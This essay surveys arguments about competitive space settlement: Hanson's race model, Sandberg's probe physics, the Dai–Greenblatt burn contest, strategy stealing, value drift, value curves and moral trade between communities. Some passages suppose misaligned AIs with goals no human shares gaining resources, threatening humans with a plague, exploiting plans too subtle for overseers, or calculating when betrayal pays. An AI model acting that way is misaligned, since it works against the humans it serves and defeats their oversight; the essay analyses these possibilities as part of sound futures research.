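Even a tiny difference in speed would matter if space went on forever. Suppose that the two sides start 10 light years apart and that the faster colonists can pass through the slower side's territory. They eventually surround it. If the slower side moves at a fraction *k* of its rival's speed, it ends up with a sphere whose radius in light years is

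10*k*/(1 − *k*²)

With a penalty of a trillionth, the radius is about five trillion light years. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so we can't reach anything beyond about 16 billion light years. The faster side would reach that limit long before it could surround its rival, and the two would divide the stars almost equally.

The result is very different for a civilization that spends a little time on what it values along the way. If it adds a year of festivals to each 100-year stop, every generation takes 201 years instead of 200, making it 0.5% slower. The formula then gives a radius of only about 1,000 light years. The civilization would keep a far larger region if its rivals had to go around its territory, which is likely if they need to stop every ten light years and it can defend its stars. A slower lineage that set out from the same place and in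 the same direction as a faster one would do much worse.

Hanson has agreed that a patient civilization could keep a large fraction of the stars if it began with a large part of the frontier. It would need the foresight and self-control to race as hard as anyone until racing could gain it nothing more. This may be easier for machines than for people, because machines can compare many copies of an instruction and correct any that have changed, so lasting errors should be far rarer than mutations in living things. But this strategy works only for values that can be postponed. A community devoted to a simple, unhurried life would have to give up that life to race, and trust its probes to restore it billions of years later.

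### Energy, dust and the richer side

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the distant future, examined the physics of the race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that a mature civilization can turn matter completely into energy. If it uses a fraction *f* of its mass for probes and the rest to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Half of the mass is then enough to send the other half at about 87% of light speed, and going faster quickly becomes expensive:

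| Speed | Fuel for each kilogram of probe | Years behind a beam of light after 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.866*c* | 1 kg | 155 |
| 0.99*c* | 6 kg | 10 |
| 0.999*c* | 21 kg | 1 |
| 0.9999*c* | 70 kg | 0.1 |

*Mass turned into energy at launch under Sandberg's formula. Braking on arrival would take more.*

The last steps in the table save very little time, but two equal competitors would each still have a reason to add more fuel, because a probe that arrives one day early gets the whole star.

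Physical damage might stop them instead. At these speeds, the thin gas between stars hits a probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. A single grain of dust can carry enough energy to blow the probe apart. He finds that few spare probes are needed up to a certain distance, but beyond it the number rises extremely fast.

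Within those limits, Sandberg expects the race for speed to use only a small part of the reachable resources. The mass of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to every star in the reachable universe. Colonists who wanted to go faster could first collect fuel from a wider region. Volume grows with the cube of width, so a region ten times as wide contains a thousand times as much fuel, and even extremely fast probes would get their fuel from a relatively small region near the start.

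He makes one important exception, for when both sides' probes are already travelling as fast as physics allows. The only way to improve the odds then is to send more probes. Each probe is like a lottery ticket, and a civilization could spend any amount on them.

Below that speed limit, the outcome depends on who is richer. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send an equally heavy but slightly faster probe to every star its rival aims for. A group with 51% of the resources could in principle take everything. If the poorer group concentrates on a few good stars, the richer one can see this and do the same, so the poorer group's best hope is secrecy and surprise.

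A group can also lose by leaving too soon. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once towards a star 200 light years away and takes 240 years to get there. The poorer group would take 361 years if it went directly, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers material from nearby stars. To arrive first, it must spend at least seven years gathering and no more than forty. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so the example shows only that a richer group can lose if it is careless.

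It is also worth waiting for better technology. On a journey of a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a delay of about a year. Civilizations able to wait would therefore probably finish developing their technology before leaving, and by then everyone would have the same engines. The weaker side would have to leave early and in secret.

If Sandberg is right about the richer side, the most important selection may happen before anyone leaves. Patient savers, or whoever else had gained the most wealth at home, would start with an advantage, and the race would turn it into near-total control. Their values might have nothing to do with space. The conclusion weakens near the speed limit, where doubling a side's resources only doubles its number of chances to win.

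### Too few generations for selection

Selection in Hanson's model also requires many steps. With hops of 10 light years, colonists crossing 50,000 light years go through 5,000 generations, which is ample time for faster habits to replace slower ones. But long-range probes may not need to stop that often. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilization could send probes to very distant places using little time and energy by astronomical standards. In their plan, one solar system launches probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes that arrive build others to settle the stars there.

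Most settlers would then be only two launches from home. Selection could hardly change values in so few steps, so the mix of values among the stars would be close to the mix among those who launched the first probes. A race could still happen, but people would have to plan for it instead of being selected for it over thousands of generations.

How realistic this is depends on dust. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg explains that the space between galaxies seems to contain little dust, because we can see very distant galaxies clearly. Within the plane of our galaxy, dust is thick enough in some directions to block light, and a fast probe would probably hit some. A long flight inside the Milky Way may therefore be more dangerous per light year than a flight to another galaxy. But flights between galaxies are much longer, so stops along the way could still be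 useful.

Hanson's model is much stronger if seeds must make many short hops than if they can make one or two long ones. Nobody has yet built a probe that could show whether long hops are feasible. Even if they are easy, rivals might waste resources by launching more probes than needed.

### How much the race would burn

The title of Hanson's 1998 paper suggests that most of the cosmic endowment would be wasted. In a 2026 online exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai used the paper to argue that settling space resembles a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using up a shared resource, although everyone would be better off if they all held back. He was disputing the idea that people with slower-growing values can always keep up by copying their rivals' methods.

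Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a civilization could send a huge number of probes at nearly top speed with a very small fraction of its resources. He argued that using more would gain it nothing, though he said he had not looked into the matter seriously. Dai answered that it could still use extra resources to send more colony ships and warships. He illustrated this with a contest in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second.

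If the players burn amounts *a* and *b*, measured in galaxies, the first player ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The first part is what the player has left at home, and the second is their share of the new galaxy. Burning slightly more reduces the first part by the amount burned and increases the second at a rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*)² per unit burned. The player stops when the loss and the gain from burning more are equal. Since the players are identical, *a* equals *b*, and the condition becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1. Each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what they own, and ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had shared the new galaxy peacefully, each would have had a whole galaxy.

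The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Changing one at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Each player burns | Fraction of the home galaxy burned |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's original contest | 0.25 galaxies | 50% |
| The prize is a tenth as large | 0.025 | 5% |
| Doubling one's spending improves the odds by only 7% | 0.025 | 5% |
| Spending above 0.005 galaxies has no effect | 0.005 | 1% |
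| Ten equal players instead of two | 0.09 | 90% |
| The prize is two galaxies | 0.5 | 100% |

*How the outcome of the contest changes with its assumptions.*

Greenblatt's view corresponds to the fourth row, where spending soon stops making a difference. Dai's view holds only if extra ships keep winning extra stars long after the first ships have reached top speed. Sandberg's lottery tickets show how this could happen, but if defenders have as large an advantage as Hanson thinks, ships that arrive second will gain very little.

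The contest also includes only one new galaxy. If the players could use one galaxy's resources to reach a thousand others directly, they might burn the whole galaxy, but that would be only about 0.1% of everything they ended up competing for. If they had to settle galaxies one after another, they might burn half of each one to compete for the next. Long hops therefore reduce the waste as well as the selection.

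Another participant in the exchange pointed out that Hanson never estimates what fraction of resources a race would destroy. His papers are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth, for example if colonists used most of the starlight that reached them during the race and then stopped. The Sun will shine steadily for roughly ten billion years in all, so a colony that captured all of its light for a century would use about a hundred-millionth of it. By Hanson's account, the leaders leave behind the resources that take a long time to use.

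Dai suggested a way around this limit. Colonists might feed a star's mass into small black holes, which give off energy as they evaporate, and so get in a short time the energy the star would have released over billions of years. If that is possible, they could use much more of the star as quick fuel. No one knows whether it could be done fast enough to matter at the front, and this may be the most important open question about how much a race would waste.

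The participant who had looked for Hanson's estimate once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably waste most of the galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question, they lowered the probability to about 30%, because the resources needed for travel rise rapidly with speed, a star is hard to use up quickly, and it may be possible to reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. They stressed how little anyone knows about the subject, and thought that fights over newly settled systems could still make a race very wasteful.

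This probability seems reasonable for the Milky Way, but it depends on people using resources sensibly after the race. Sandberg warns that using resources too early could reduce what a civilization achieves with them by a factor of up to 10^30, because the same energy can do far more in the distant future. Colonists who distrusted their neighbours might use everything immediately to keep others from getting it. Travel would then account for very little of the loss.

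Waste also affects some values more than others. Suppose one of Dai's two players is a pure expander that values its half of the home galaxy only as fuel, so it burns all of it. The other player does best by burning about 0.21 galaxies, which leaves it with 0.29 at home and wins it 29% of the new galaxy. The expander takes the remaining 71%. If the other player also burned everything, it would win half of the new galaxy but have only 0.5 galaxies in total instead of 0.59.

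## Whether slower-growing values can copy the winners' methods

Copying a rival usually requires less sacrifice than it did in Dai's contest, where matching a pure expander was not worthwhile. A community that fears being outgrown can save as much as its rivals, or launch as many probes, and then pursue its own goals once it has nothing to gain from growing further. If everyone who cares about the distant future does this, selection will favour patience and competence but no particular goal.

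### Strategy stealing

Writers on AI call this reply *strategy stealing*, which means matching a rival's growth by copying its methods while keeping one's own goals. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

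In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AIs with goals that no human shares control 1% of all resources. The humans could divide their 99% among 99 groups, each as rich as the AIs and using the same methods. All hundred groups would be alike in everything that affects the contest, so each could expect to win a hundredth of whatever they compete for, and humans could expect to keep 99%.

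Strategy stealing works only under certain conditions. The humans must be able to gain *flexible influence*, such as money or territory, that they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The copying side must also be at least as large as its rival, because some methods depend on having many allies. And the contest must not favour particular goals, as a parliament with obscure procedures might. Christiano lists eleven ways strategy stealing could fail, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from.

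In an earlier essay, Christiano argued that selection has historically favoured people who simply wanted things that lead to growth, because people rarely work backwards from a goal centuries away and can't produce children who reliably share their values. Other Jewish Israelis could keep pace with the Haredim by having five or six children each, but few people would reorganize their lives to affect the population of 2065. Christiano expects machines to be better at long-range planning and at building successors that share their aims.

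### Falling behind once or every year

Most people also want things for themselves now. If the AIs in Christiano's example have 1% of resources and spend all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it, the AIs get about 9% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

Whether he is right depends on how the spending grows. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, and the faster-growing one spends nothing.

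| What the slower community spends | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All its income for ten years, then nothing | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 2% of its original wealth every year | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2% of its current wealth every year | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.005% |

*The slower community's share of the two communities' wealth.*

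A community can fund a fixed yearly allowance with only part of its wealth. If it starts with 100 coins, it can set aside 40, which earn the 2 coins it spends each year, and let the other 60 grow as fast as its rival's. But if its spending rises with its wealth, as most people's does, it falls further behind every year, and its share of their combined wealth shrinks to almost nothing.

Wei Dai told Christiano that even a one-time loss could amount to much of the value of the universe, if people would have cared more about the distant future had they thought harder. Dai also doubted that people could copy every strategy. An AI that does only what its users endorse may have to pass up a plan too subtle for them to understand, while a rival AI can use it at once.

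### Rivals who don't want a truce

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this question in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He separates two problems that people often confuse. One is the arms race, in which all sides would prefer that everyone build fewer weapons, so they have a reason to make and enforce an agreement. Even an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would have such a reason, because it would rather not burn galaxies that it could make into paperclips. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races, partly because better technology may make promises easier to check.

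He worries more about pure expanders, which he called "locusts," a name he later regretted. A pure expander might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone with another use for the galaxy would think the loss far outweighed the gain, but the expander gives up nothing it wants, so it has no reason to agree to slow down.

That is true of an expander that values speed, or burning things, for its own sake. One that values territory might accept a bribe. In Dai's contest, the other player could hand over the 71% of the new galaxy that the expander would have won anyway. Neither side would burn anything, and the other player would finish with 0.79 galaxies instead of 0.59. But the expander would still have half a galaxy of fuel for its next race.

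How much pure expanders could take depends largely on whether settlers can defend what they reach first without using many resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought such easy defence was about 80% likely, and concluded that leaving expanders alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. This calculation treats the loss as almost nothing if defence is easy and almost total otherwise. Distance favours defenders, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might also be the easiest to hit.

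Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little by choosing the rival that is hardest to copy. It would be astonishing if one set of values could keep up with every possible rival, and strategy stealing only has to work against rivals that actually appear. He still thinks the danger is serious enough that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition.

### Methods that a community can't or won't copy

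A community that refuses to lie or break promises is at a disadvantage against one that does both. The common rules of a free-association framework would remove part of this disadvantage by forbidding everyone to use force or fraud. But they would still allow many methods that some communities find repugnant, such as shunning members who leave or making copies of whichever worker will accept the lowest pay.

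Copying the winners' methods can also help a community keep up while undermining the values it meant to protect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes advanced AIs that run huge numbers of small programs similar enough to the pain systems in our brains to suffer. Owners might use such AIs anyway because they are profitable. A community that wanted less suffering could keep its share of the stars by using them too, but it would then cause the kind of suffering it had hoped to prevent.

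Communities with more to protect can't always copy a rival's threats. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make an equivalent threat. Christiano thinks people could be put into storage in an emergency and revived later, though most would hate the idea. A small group might also threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, and the majority can't gain by copying that threat because it has more to lose.

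A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised *vacuum decay* as an extreme version of this danger. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another comment put the chance that someone could trigger it at about 40%. If someone could, other groups would have to watch even a group with very few resources, however well they kept up with it.

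Christiano imagines that people might be easier to win over to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to the complicated mix of things most of them care about now. A community with complicated values could then hire equally good recruiters and still lose to a rival whose values are easier to explain.

Caution may be a greater disadvantage in a race than any other virtue. Christiano doubts that recklessness gives much of an advantage, but a commenter on Carlsmith's talk feared that in a rush to launch probes, anyone who stopped to think would fall behind. How much a civilization loses by waiting depends on the competition. With no rivals, it could think for a thousand years and lose less than a millionth of the galaxies it could reach, but a rival that set out from the same solar system during those years could take nearly all of those galaxies.

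### Concern about suffering

Jim Buhler's essay series *What values will control the Future?* (2023) applies this reasoning to space. His "grabby values" thesis is that some values make their holders better at taking territory, so these values will be overrepresented among the most powerful civilizations. He considers this almost trivially true and thinks the open question is how strong the effect is.

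His main example is concern about suffering. Suppose that settling a star at full speed creates ten units of happiness and two of suffering. People who care only about happiness have no reason to be careful. People who care equally about both value the star at eight, or at nine if settling it more carefully would halve the suffering. They should be willing to give up to a ninth of their stars for this. If full speed created nine units of suffering, halving it would raise each star's value from 1 to 5.5, and they should be willing to give up 82% of their stars.

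They can't wait until after the race to deal with the suffering, because some of it would happen on the way, in wars between settlers or in the programs that run the probes. Buhler adds that people who worry most about suffering often doubt that anyone should settle space. They could join a less scrupulous expedition and try to make it gentler, but he expects such expeditions to gradually get rid of members who slow them down.

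One objection from readers of the series was that nobody can pull far ahead if even half-hearted settlers can travel at close to the speed of light. One reader thought that selection was fairly weak, since the people now competing to control advanced AI seemed only somewhat more grasping than average. Another cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society can keep gaining knowledge only if it tolerates criticism. Such a society might correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones.

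One reader also observed that religious people put much effort into worship and still tend to have more children. Buhler replied that people today are rich enough to survive with almost any values, and that this won't last. Iannaccone's account of strict churches suggests a better answer to Buhler, which is that a demanding practice can help a group grow by keeping its members committed. Concern about suffering might do the same for a community that recruits people or depends on their trust, but it would help much less on a probe traveling to an uninhabited star.

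### Three communities that might try

Members of a community might work twenty hours a week and spend their afternoons with friends. They could work forty hours and invest the extra income so that their descendants could have even longer afternoons. But the present members want this life for themselves, and working forty hours would not give it to them.

Automation could help communities with slower-growing values. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. If machines did the work of increasing a community's wealth, its members could keep their afternoons free and live on a fixed allowance, as in the third row of the table. Their share of total wealth would fall at first and then hold steady. They could not also keep their share of the population, and the plan would fail if they wanted to live more lavishly as their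 wealth grew.

A village of 300 people who value its smallness has a harder choice. If they only want everyone in a village to know everyone else, they can found new villages whenever theirs gets crowded, as the Hutterites do. If they want to be few and to leave most of the land alone, they object to growth itself. Investing quietly wouldn't help, since a village that owned half the world's machines would be small only in population. Such people can preserve their way of life only if their neighbours leave them alone.

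The third community wants as many good lives as possible, no matter who lives them or when. Like the civilization that postponed its happy lives until after the race, it can copy the expanders almost completely. It must still avoid methods that cause enormous suffering, and make sure that its successors eventually stop racing.

So strategy stealing still favours some final goals, namely those whose benefits people can postpone and add together, such as a larger number of good lives. Christiano accepts that preferences about one's own near future will lose influence, and expects the long-term preferences that remain to be mostly generous. A utilitarian may find this reassuring, but people usually start communities to live a certain way themselves, and a community can't postpone that for a thousand years.

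### When growth stops being a means

A community that grows first and pursues its goals later must also prevent *value drift*, a gradual change in what its successors want. In Hanson's example of short hops, colonists launch about 5,000 times in crossing the galaxy. For a lineage to have a 90% chance of arriving with its values unchanged, the chance of drift at each launch could be no more than 1 in 47,000. With only two launches, it could be about 5% at each. Long hops therefore make it much easier to grow now and pursue other goals later.

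Checking the values of each new generation takes time. A lineage that tolerates changes in its successors' values can skip the checks and try new designs sooner, so selection may favour allowing some drift in values. This has a limit, because a lineage whose values changed completely at every step would not be spreading any particular values. Selection would continue even if values were copied perfectly. The online essay *The future of values* points out that even if all parents could choose children who shared their values exactly, some would still have more children than others.

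Distance makes checking harder. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a 2026 talk on competition among many AIs, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light years away. The probe could exchange only a few messages with home. A civilization that expected the probe's aims to change would have no reason to send it, so the farthest galaxies would be left to civilizations that don't care who inherits them.

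The most worrying drift is towards valuing growth itself. Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes everyone this way, because people who love a useful thing for its own sake need no further reason to pursue it. An organization that expands in order to do good will tend to promote the people best at expanding, many of whom will enjoy it. The Cistercian monks founded their order in 1098 to live simply and work with their own hands. By the thirteenth century, their abbeys were among England's largest wool producers, and critics accused them of clearing villages to make room for sheep.

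Selection can't favour a faithful lineage or a pure expander over the other as long as they behave identically. They differ only when it is time to stop expanding. In a competition for stars, that time comes when no unclaimed stars remain within reach. Growth by saving has no such endpoint, because whoever starts spending first loses share to everyone who waits. A community that plans to grow now and enjoy the results later therefore needs to decide in advance when to switch, and to give that decision to someone who won't benefit from postponing it.

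Even if growth became everyone's goal, other values might survive because they were useful. Millidge argues that competition produced human affection, curiosity and anger at cheats, since groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He expects similar values to develop among AIs if many of them have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. He adds that AIs able to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them might not need anything like a moral rule.

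One reader replied that an AI with more computers could make more copies of itself and would not need friends. Another said he could imagine trust and play among machines, but saw no reason to think either would extend to humans. Millidge's own conditions support that doubt, because such cooperation protects those who can help or retaliate, and a small community that had declined to grow might be able to do neither.

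## Values that need limited resources and values that always want more

How much a community loses by being outgrown depends on how much extra resources would help it achieve what it values. Monks who need only one valley can decline to grow and lose nothing they value when strangers settle a distant galaxy, as long as the strangers leave the valley alone. A community that wants as many happy lives as possible could lose a great deal, because the strangers may use the galaxy for something else.

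### Value curves

A *value curve* shows how fully a community could realize its values with each amount of resources. The numbers on the curve come from how the community compares gambles. If it thinks that one galaxy for certain is as good as a 99% chance of 1,000 galaxies and a 1% chance of nothing, then one galaxy gives it 99% of the value of 1,000 galaxies. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the same method to value whole futures.

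Here are three possible curves, where *x* is the number of galaxies a community holds:

| Curve | 1 galaxy | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off: *x*/(*x* + 0.01) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + *x*) | 10% | 35% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Linear: *x* | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

*Value of each holding, as a percentage of the value of 1,000 galaxies.*

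Values with a curve that levels off early are resource-satiable, and values with a linear curve are resource-insatiable. A logarithmic curve is harder to classify because it never stops rising, but each further unit of value takes twice as many resources as the last. How much a community gains from more resources depends largely on where the counting starts. If value rises by one unit each time a community doubles its holdings from a single star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth about 37 units. All 20 billion galaxies within reach would add only another 34, so one galaxy would already give the community about half the value it could get from all of them.

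The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue for sharing the gains from advanced AI widely. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Such people should prefer a deal that guarantees everyone a share to a contest for the whole. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, concludes that compromise may be easier than people expect. However, a utilitarian who counts total happiness would value the certain galaxy and the gamble equally.

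### Needing little, ignoring others and staying small

Needing little is different from not caring what others do elsewhere, and from not wanting to grow. A sect might need only one valley and still be outraged by blasphemy in any galaxy. A collector who wants to own as many galaxies as possible may not care what anyone does with the rest. Environmentalists who want most of the cosmos left untouched don't want to expand, but they can't get what they want unless everyone else leaves billions of galaxies alone.

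A community that needs little may also expand to put empty space between itself and neighbours it distrusts. And a community of people with modest needs can still keep wanting more if they have large families, because each generation needs more room than the last.

Being outgrown does the least harm to a community that needs little, ignores what happens elsewhere and can safely stay small. If such a community has the levelling-off curve, it can settle one galaxy and leave the other 999 to other communities. It then holds 0.1% of the territory but gets 99% of the value it would have got from all 1,000. If the others go on to settle all 20 billion galaxies within reach, its share falls to one in 20 billion, but it is no worse off. Europe's foragers, by contrast, lost the land they lived on as well as their share of the continent.

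### A trade over 1,000 galaxies

Communities with resource-satiable values also make good trading partners for communities with linear values. For example, a satiable community and a linear community might each own 500 galaxies. The linear community wants as many people as possible and feeds them partly from factory farms. The satiable community gets up to 90 points from its own way of life, following the levelling-off curve, and another 10 if there are no factory farms anywhere. Closing the farms would make the linear community's galaxies 2% less productive.

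| Arrangement | Satiable community (points out of 100) | Linear community (equivalent in galaxies) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 galaxies each, farms stay open | 90.0 | 500 |
| 100 and 900, farms close | 100.0 | 882 |
| 1 and 999, farms close | 99.1 | 979 |
| 1 and 999, farms stay open | 89.1 | 999 |

*What each community gets from four arrangements.*

If the farms close, both communities do better than under the equal split as long as the satiable one keeps between about 0.08 and 490 galaxies. The gains are large because the satiable community gives up galaxies it can hardly use, in return for a change that leaves the linear community only slightly worse off. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord defines "moral trade" as exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully.

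MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with common-sense values take the Milky Way, utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and each side gets nearly the best future it could imagine. Communities could also trade when one wants goods sooner than another, or is more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy. The engineer Eric Drexler argues more generally, in his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that greatly expanded resources make new deals possible that leave almost everyone better off.

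In the last row of the table, the linear community takes 999 galaxies before anyone negotiates. The satiable community's own way of life loses less than one point, but the community has nothing left to offer in exchange for closing the farms. When others outgrow a community like this, it mainly loses bargaining power.

The trade also moves nearly all the territory to the linear community, just as selection would. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people whose value curves flatten out will trade away most of their resources to people whose curves are linear. If linear values end up governing 99.9% of space, everyone else could therefore have lost out to selection or gladly traded their territory away.

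### When one galaxy isn't enough

A community that keeps one galaxy in 1,000 depends on its neighbours' restraint, or on someone who can enforce the agreement. If it had a 1% chance of being conquered every million years, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 million years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible, which would make the community's survival much more likely. If defence is as easy as Hanson thinks, the community might also be able to protect itself.

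A subtler danger is that laws could stop a small community from living as it wishes, even if it keeps its galaxy. Under majority rule, a large group can ban something it cares little about, even when a small group cares about it a great deal. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the prohibition in most rich countries of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods that money can buy.

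Many people's values also level off for good things but not for bad ones. To them, a thousand paradises may seem barely better than one, but a thousand torture chambers seem much worse than one. People with such values need few resources for themselves but still care strongly about what happens elsewhere.

*No Easy Eutopia* shows how sensitive these values can be. In its example, a happy society around one star already achieves half of the greatest possible value, and bad things subtract as much value as equally good things add. If people settle all 10^22 stars within reach and the society around just one of them is as bad as the happy one is good, the good approaches 100% but the bad subtracts 50%, so the whole future has less than half of its possible value.

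One could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve, so that one bad star in 10^22 would hardly matter. But then a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough happy galaxies, would count as no better than extinction, and adding a single happy star would raise that future's value from zero to half the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably find this strange, though they think subtracting first is probably the only way for a moral view to be easy to satisfy.

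### Linear values lose in proportion

Under total utilitarianism, the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, so value rises roughly linearly with resources. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value that utilitarians could achieve with every galaxy within reach. If they controlled 10% of those galaxies, they would get 10% of that value, plus whatever the other 90% produced, which might be little. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so galaxies of ordinarily happy people could have much less value than the same galaxies put to the best use.

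Even a curve that levels off can be almost linear over the range that people can affect. If it measures the goodness of the whole universe, it must include any civilizations too far away for us to reach. All the galaxies that people from Earth could settle might add only a tiny amount to that total, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. People with such values would then have the same reason as a utilitarian to want every galaxy. A levelling-off curve makes a community satiable only if it measures what the community itself has or does.

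Two communities with linear values usually have less to offer each other. Neither has spare galaxies, so both can gain only by finding a use of resources that serves both sets of values, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a *hybrid good*. If one community wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they might fill all 1,000 galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise. This beats an equal split if each side values the hybrid more than half as much as its own preferred use of the same resources. At most, a hybrid could give each side twice what it would get from an equal split.

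Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that care about worshipping different gods may find no act that honours both gods, while either group could easily trade with people who care mainly about forests.

Forethought's 2026 essay on moral public goods finds much larger gains when many people share a weak preference. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values simulations of themselves, and values flourishing civilizations a thousandth as much for the same resources. Acting alone, each person fills their galaxy with simulations and gets one unit of value. If they all agree to create civilizations instead, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total.

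But each person would do slightly better, getting about 1,001 units, by keeping their own galaxy for simulations while everyone else contributed to the civilizations. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this incentive, but it fails if even one person refuses. People might even change their values so that nobody could expect them to contribute. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is currently the best solution. Nozick's minimal state has no such power, so communities under his rules would have to rely on voluntary contracts, and linear values that many people share weakly might get much less than those people would all prefer.

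### Threats

In the trade over 1,000 galaxies, the linear community ran factory farms because they took few resources. It could instead build farms it had no use for, just so that others would give it resources to close them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the victims of such a threat lose resources if they agree and see animals suffer if they refuse, so they would have been better off if the community threatening them had never existed.

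A rule against force between communities might not prevent this, because the extortionist would harm only animals on its own territory. People who care most about cruelty may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, but they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

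They use these considerations to ask when trade would lead to a *mostly great* future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. They assume that at least a small minority holds the correct moral view and acts on it.

| If the correct values... | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| level off, and good things can make up for bad ones | Likely | Likely |
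| level off, but bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| level off, and count good and bad separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| are linear | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| are linear, and bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Doubtful |

*MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.*

So preventing threats helps most of the values that level off, but it doesn't solve the problem for linear ones. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through arguments like these, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which still implies that we should expect to lose most of the possible value.

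### Longer lives and more computing

The case for easy compromise depends on ordinary self-interest levelling off, as it mostly does today. A billionaire can't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence could soon stop ageing from limiting lifespans. If people also lived as software, a thousand times as much computing power might give them a thousand times as many years of experience, and someone with one galaxy would have good reason to envy someone with 1,000.

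In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives two reasons why self-interested demand for resources might still level off. In a single continuous life, each experience builds on earlier ones, so the computations must happen in order, and physics limits how many sequential computations extra resources can add. People also may not value extra years in proportion to their number. Bostrom thinks most would choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble offers 3,000 on average.

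These are good replies for someone who wants one very long life, but not for someone who thinks 2,000 happy copies of himself are twice as good as 1,000, or who wants a shrine on every planet. Competition for rank is another difficulty. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) observes that a person who wants to be the richest stops wanting more wealth once he is, but a million people with the same wish can't all be satisfied.

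A weak desire can account for most of a person's spending once her stronger desires are satisfied. In a simplified version of one of Forethought's examples, a person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.025*y*, where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on basic comforts and *y* the number she spends on simulations of herself. She spends her first $400 on comforts, because until then another dollar spent on them adds more satisfaction than the 0.025 she would get from simulations. She spends every further dollar on simulations. With $400 she seems easy to satisfy, but with $1 million she gets 20 units of satisfaction from comforts and almost 25,000 from simulations. Someone who seems content with a house and a garden today might therefore have nearly linear values if she owned a galaxy.

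The weak desire could be a wish to help others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year. They take this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger share of their wealth on helping others even if they were vastly richer. They also note that the timing of a bargain matters, because people who negotiated now might settle for enough to meet their ordinary needs, while people who were already very rich would be bargaining over the desires that never level off.

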